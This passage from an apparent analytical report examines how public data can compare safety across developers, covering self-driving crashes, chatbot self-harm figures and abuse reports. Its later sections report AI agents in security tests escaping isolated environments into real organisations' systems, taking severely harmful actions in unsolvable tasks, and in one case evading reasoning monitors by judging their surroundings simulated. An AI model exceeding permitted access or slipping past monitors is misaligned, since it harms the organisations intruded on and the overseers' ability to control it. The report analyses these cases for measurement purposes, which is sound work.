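| Phoenix | 1.53 | 0.96 | 4.56 | 5.55 |
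| San Francisco | 2.44 | 1.41 | 2.72 | 2.03 |

Waymo's crash rate fell in both cities. Changes in roads or police reporting should also affect human drivers, so their crash rate can stand in for a year effect. Relative to human drivers, the slope of Waymo's log crash rate against log mileage is −0.57 in Phoenix and −0.15 in San Francisco. The precision-weighted average is −0.32, which means that each doubling of mileage went with a 20% lower rate. This average is based on only 55 crashes, and its 95% interval runs from −0.74 to +0.10.

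Even a precise slope would not show that volume was the cause, because Waymo also changed its software and vehicles in these years and expanded to new parts of each city. Waymo usually pools all versions of its system because splitting the miles by version leaves too few crashes to analyse.

The reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82% between December 2025 and June 2026, but this adds little because Waymo drove about 4 million miles a week throughout, leaving hardly any growth to test. An older count suggests a large improvement, though Waymo may have counted or matched those crashes differently. An example on its website gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. With about 80 crashes in total by June 2026, the rate over the next 200 million miles would be only 0.23 per million. But the example implies 71% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reported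 84% fewer before it and 83% fewer after it.

Expansion to new cities can change a developer's average even if its driving in each city stays the same. Waymo has had 82% fewer injury crashes than expected overall, but 73% fewer outside San Francisco. If most of its future growth is outside San Francisco, the overall figure will move towards 73% and Waymo will seem to be getting worse. The set of cities in the analysis has already changed between editions, with Atlanta added in 2026.

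Including freeway miles, by contrast, would probably lower the crude crash rate and make the average crash more severe, because freeway crashes are usually rarer per mile but happen at higher speeds. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven few freeway miles. An analyst should estimate separate rates for each city and road type, and measure growth within them.

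Full mileage is available for only one company, so nobody can estimate whether large developers are safer than small ones. Waymo has a lower rate of reported crashes than Tesla and far more miles, but the two companies differ in many ways besides size.

### Why not count disengagements?

A disengagement happens when a test driver takes over from the automated system or the system hands back control. California has published companies' yearly totals, and disengagements are far more common than crashes, so they seem to solve the problem of small counts. They also suit a recurrent-event model, which follows each company's cars as their miles accumulate:

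rate of company j after m miles = exp(a + u_j) × h(m)

Here u_j is the developer effect, and the curve h(m) shows how the rate changes with experience. The model can show whether takeovers become rarer as testing continues and whether one company persistently has more of them than another.

Disengagement rates are hard to compare because a disengagement is a decision, usually a cautious one. Suppose two companies' cars each get into 10 dangerous situations per million miles. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 200 times per million miles. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over 20 times. The second company looks ten times safer, although its cars are no better and its drivers are more likely to react too late. A company can also lower its total by testing on easy roads.

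Takeovers also complicate the crash record, because if a driver grabs the wheel a second before impact, a company could say that a human was driving. The federal order's 30-second window prevents this, and the IIHS researchers also counted such crashes as automated. Once a company removes its drivers, nobody in the car can take over, so the takeover series ends just as the public service begins. Records of remote takeovers could replace it, but the federal order requires a report only when there is a crash.

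## What can public data say about the developers of chatbots and agents?

Companies that run self-driving cars have to report crashes to one agency under one definition. The new reporting laws for chatbots and agents cover very few events, so developers mostly choose which harms to publish figures on, and each defines them in its own way. The best candidates for comparing developers are conversations about self-harm, reports of child sexual abuse material, and cases in which AI agents entered real systems during tests.

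### Conversations about self-harm

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025, that would be about 1.3 million people a week. This figure measures exposure rather than incidents, because many of these people will have received a good reply.

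Other developers have published little that matches. Google had released no equivalent for Gemini by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Anthropic's nearest figure is the share of conversations with signs of severe vulnerability in *Who's in Charge?*, about 1 in 300:

| Developer | Share | Of what | Signs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.15% | Weekly users | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent |
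| OpenAI | 0.05% | Messages | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Weekly users | Possible psychosis or mania |
| Anthropic | 0.33% | Conversations | Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis |

OpenAI's first two figures describe the same people using the same product, but one is three times the other. If a rival with identical users published only the share of messages, its rate would appear to be a third of ChatGPT's. Anthropic's figure uses a third unit and includes crises unrelated to suicide.

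Even if developers agreed on a definition, small errors in detection could distort the comparison because the signs are so rare. Suppose 0.10% of users at each of two developers are planning suicide, and both developers' classifiers catch 90% of them. One classifier also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other users, and the other wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. The first developer would report 0.10% and the second 0.19%. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its later figures may not be comparable with these.

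In 2026 OpenAI described work on recognising risks that become clear only over many messages. If it used the same detection to estimate prevalence, the 0.15% figure could rise even if the users had not changed.

The quality of replies is also hard to measure. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies on mental health, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Equally good chatbots from two developers could therefore get different scores if different clinicians rated them.

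### One company's rates applied to every chatbot

Mengesha and colleagues built their estimate of bad replies about self-harm from OpenAI's figures in four steps:

1. They estimated the weekly American users of all chatbots from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the roughly 18% of its users who are American. The total rises from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
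2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation each week. That gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They assumed that the chatbot replied badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model.
4. They multiplied the two for each month and added up the months, which gives 2.4 million bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

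These yearly totals produce the fall in the rate from 60% to 33%. The total rose by two thirds in 2025, but the monthly number of bad replies was falling fast by the end of the year. By the same method, chatbots gave roughly 600,000 bad replies in July and about 130,000 in December.

The totals are probably too high, because the percentages in the third step come from OpenAI's tests on especially difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary use. The direction of the change is better supported. OpenAI estimates that bad replies in real conversations about self-harm became 65% less frequent after its autumn update, which is close to the assumed drop from 20% to 8%, a 60% reduction.

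This estimate can't compare developers, because it gives them all the same rate. For any developer in December 2025,

bad replies / conversations = (users × 0.15% × 8%) / (users × 0.15%) = 8%

The number of users cancels out, so Gemini and Character.AI both get a rate of 8%, even though Character.AI is a companion service that is popular with teenagers and designed to agree with its users. Developers can differ only in their number of bad replies, which depends entirely on their size.

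The assumption also affects the trend. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. If every other chatbot had kept replying badly 60% of the time, the overall rate would have been roughly 43% in 2025 and would have fallen by less than 30% since 2024.

Incident databases cannot supply the missing rates. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's monitor, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about chatbots' behaviour. Three cases are too few to rank developers, even if each source named the right one.

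### Child-abuse reports and banned accounts

American companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they become aware of it. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports to NCMEC, and Anthropic (2026) gives 15,079.

OpenAI therefore sent 8.4 times as many reports as Anthropic. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users early in the year, so the two companies would have the same number of reports per user if Claude had about 107 million, and Anthropic would have the higher rate if Claude had fewer. But Claude's user total is missing, and the products also differ. Anthropic describes scanning for material that people upload, while OpenAI's products also generate images.

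Reports also don't correspond one-to-one with incidents, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image, and its total includes supplements to earlier reports. Many reports concern images that existed before anyone uploaded them to a chatbot, so a high count can reflect thorough scanning.

Anthropic's figures show how quickly such counts can grow:

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
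|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to NCMEC | 613 pieces of content | 5,005 pieces of content | 15,079 reports |
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic relied on hash matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of known images (Anthropic, 2025). By the next report, it had added classifiers, which can also recognise new images, and the count was eight times as high (Anthropic, 2026).

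Matches with known images account for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports in early 2026, and classifiers for only 2,018. The matches alone are about 20 times the total count a year earlier, so the classifiers don't explain the whole increase. More users, longer lists of known images, wider scanning or more abuse could each explain the growth in matches. The change from counting pieces of content to counting reports makes the trend even harder to interpret.

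Bans rose nearly eightfold in half a year. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%, which suggests that Anthropic banned more broadly and caught more innocent users. The grounds for a ban have also widened. In early 2025 Anthropic described banning people for breaking its usage policy, but it now also mentions its terms of service and its list of supported countries. The 11.4 million bans may therefore include people who only logged in from an unsupported country.

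The national figures contain an even larger distortion. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI from companies and the public in 2025. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images while searching datasets for training AI. Ranking developers by report count would put Amazon far ahead of the others because it checked its training data. NCMEC could do little with Amazon's reports, since they contained nothing useful about offenders or victims.

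Companies also disagree on what makes a report "linked to AI". The reporting form has a "Generative AI" box, and Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that its meaning depends on which company ticks it. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* adds that more than 133,000 of the AI-linked reports contained too little information to tell how AI was used.

Legal reporting duties also change the counts. After a 2024 law required companies to report child sex trafficking, reports of it more than quadrupled between 2024 and 2025. NCMEC thinks the new numbers more realistically reflect how much trafficking there already was.

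### Agents that entered real systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six test runs. All three incidents involved tests by Irregular, an outside company. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a similar incident with the same firm.

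Models from Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also acted outside their limits in security tests. Robinson (2026) warns against treating these cases as the same failure repeated in *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence*. For example, some models got past a barrier, while others found an opening a tester had left by mistake. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

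The public record offers this much about each developer's count, exposure and reporting probability:

| Developer | Known cases | Exposure | How the cases came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 incidents in 7 runs | 141,006 runs or 481 million transcripts | Its own search, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, one with Irregular, and at least 12 websites | No public figure | Its own disclosure and outside researchers |
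| Google | 3 companies | No public figure | Confirmed by Google |
| Meta | At least 1 company | No public figure | Confirmed by Meta |

The denominator is close to arbitrary even for Anthropic. Its first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic (2026) then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to security. The rate of affected runs fell by a factor of about 2,900, from 4.3 per 100,000 to 1.5 per 100 million, even though the number of known incidents had increased.

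BTW Media makes the same objection to the first figure, saying it describes the scope of a review, not a universal failure rate. Nobody has published the right denominator, which would be the number of runs in which Claude had a target to attack and an open internet connection.

The reporting probability is also uncertain. Anthropic reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If OpenAI had kept quiet in July, Anthropic might not have looked, and its public count might still be zero.

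Anthropic's second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Both searches relied on AI to read the transcripts, so they could have missed the same incidents, even though a capture-recapture calculation would suggest that none are missing. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the monitors missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated.

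OpenAI's incident count depends partly on what outside researchers find. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that independent researchers identified more sites where agents had acted without permission. The researchers could say only that OpenAI seemed to have built these agents. A developer whose agents leave recognisable traces will have more such cases attributed to it than one whose agents are hard to identify.

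All these counts may be tiny fractions of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Parekh (2026) quotes in *AI* the article's description of the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Anthropic had reported only four serious incidents earlier that month, so most of these incidents are presumably milder, unconfirmed or at OpenAI. A combined total for two companies can't show which has more, and the number of confirmed incidents will depend on where each company sets its threshold.

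### Unwanted actions per run

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the only comparison here in which one tester gave different developers' models the same tasks. It ran seven models 122 times in two simulated computer networks, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test, in 10 runs:

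| Model | Runs | Runs with unwanted actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI found no resulting harm, so these are near misses. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If the runs had been independent, a difference as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But if the nine Mythos 5 runs amounted to only three independent events, chance could easily explain the difference.

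Errors in the setup may also have contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its limits. If Mythos 5 had more of these runs, that alone would have made it look worse. The result justifies examining Mythos 5 more closely, but it provides little evidence about Anthropic's other models and even less about ordinary use.

Anthropic has published its own rates from simulations of the Mythos 5 incident and of similar situations. In a task with no solution inside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The comparison is useful because the models faced the same situation. However, before doing harm, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is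 cautious about what they would do in reality.

The 80% comes from a situation designed to provoke the behaviour, while the seven affected runs come from a search through 481 million mostly unrelated transcripts. A developer could truthfully quote either kind of figure, but comparing one developer's provoked rate with another's rate across all transcripts would be meaningless.

### The data that a comparison needs

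A usable dataset would have one row for each developer, product, kind of use and quarter, with these columns:

| Column | Contents | Available today |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and product | Who built the model, with other companies' apps listed separately | When the source names them |
| Kind of use | Topic or task, sorted by one classifier for all developers | Topic shares for ChatGPT, without business accounts |
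| Quarter | When the harm began | For about half of incidents |
| Exposure | Conversations, or agent tasks and hours | Mostly irregular user totals |
| Recorded incidents | Separate events that caused harm, with near misses in their own column | Partly |
| Shared cause | A label linking incidents from the same fault or tester | Rarely |
| Discovery | Whether the developer, a victim, a tester or the press found it | Often |
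| Safeguards | On, reduced or off | For some tests |
| Audited exposure | Conversations or tasks in a random sample that an independent reviewer checked | No |
| Audited incidents | Incidents that the reviewer found | No |

Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents they matched to company filings. For the rest they used the date in the database, which may fall in a later quarter. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from tests by one outside partner, so without the label for shared causes, an analyst might blame the developer for a tester's mistakes.

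For self-harm in the last quarter of 2025, the public figures fill only a few cells:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 850 million weekly | 650 million monthly | – |
| Users with signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% weekly | – | – |
| Bad replies in real use | 65% less frequent, with no starting level | – | – |
| Audited conversations | – | – | – |

The audit columns would make the largest difference. Let λ be the true incident rate for developer j, product i, kind of use k and quarter t. The model would be

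log(λ) = a + c_k + d_t + g_W × (x_jt − mean x_j) + g_B × mean x_j + u_j + w_i + v_jt

where d_t is an effect for each quarter, w_i is an effect for each product, and the other terms are the ones for kind of use, volume and developer from the earlier models. Two counts would then inform the same rate:

mean audited incidents = audited exposure × λ

mean recorded incidents = exposure × λ × reporting probability of developer j

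The first equation contains no reporting probability, so the audit can show whether a developer has more incidents or just more publicity. If the reviewer misses some incidents, the comparison between developers still holds as long as the reviewer misses the same share for each developer. With few developers, the analyst should probably leave out g_B.

Such an audit of self-harm conversations would be fairly small. Suppose one chatbot replies badly in 1% of them and another in 1.5%. A random sample of 8,000 relevant conversations from each would contain about 80 and 120 bad replies, enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. Over a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT alone, so finding enough conversations would not be difficult. It would be harder to protect privacy and ensure that the same classifier selects the conversations at both developers.

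*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers build a shared database from public incidents and their customers' private records, which don't depend on news coverage. Serious agent incidents would still be too rare for a random audit to find. At the rate Anthropic found, a random sample of a million transcripts would almost certainly contain none, so an independent body would have to search each developer's full logs, using the same detection software for all of them.
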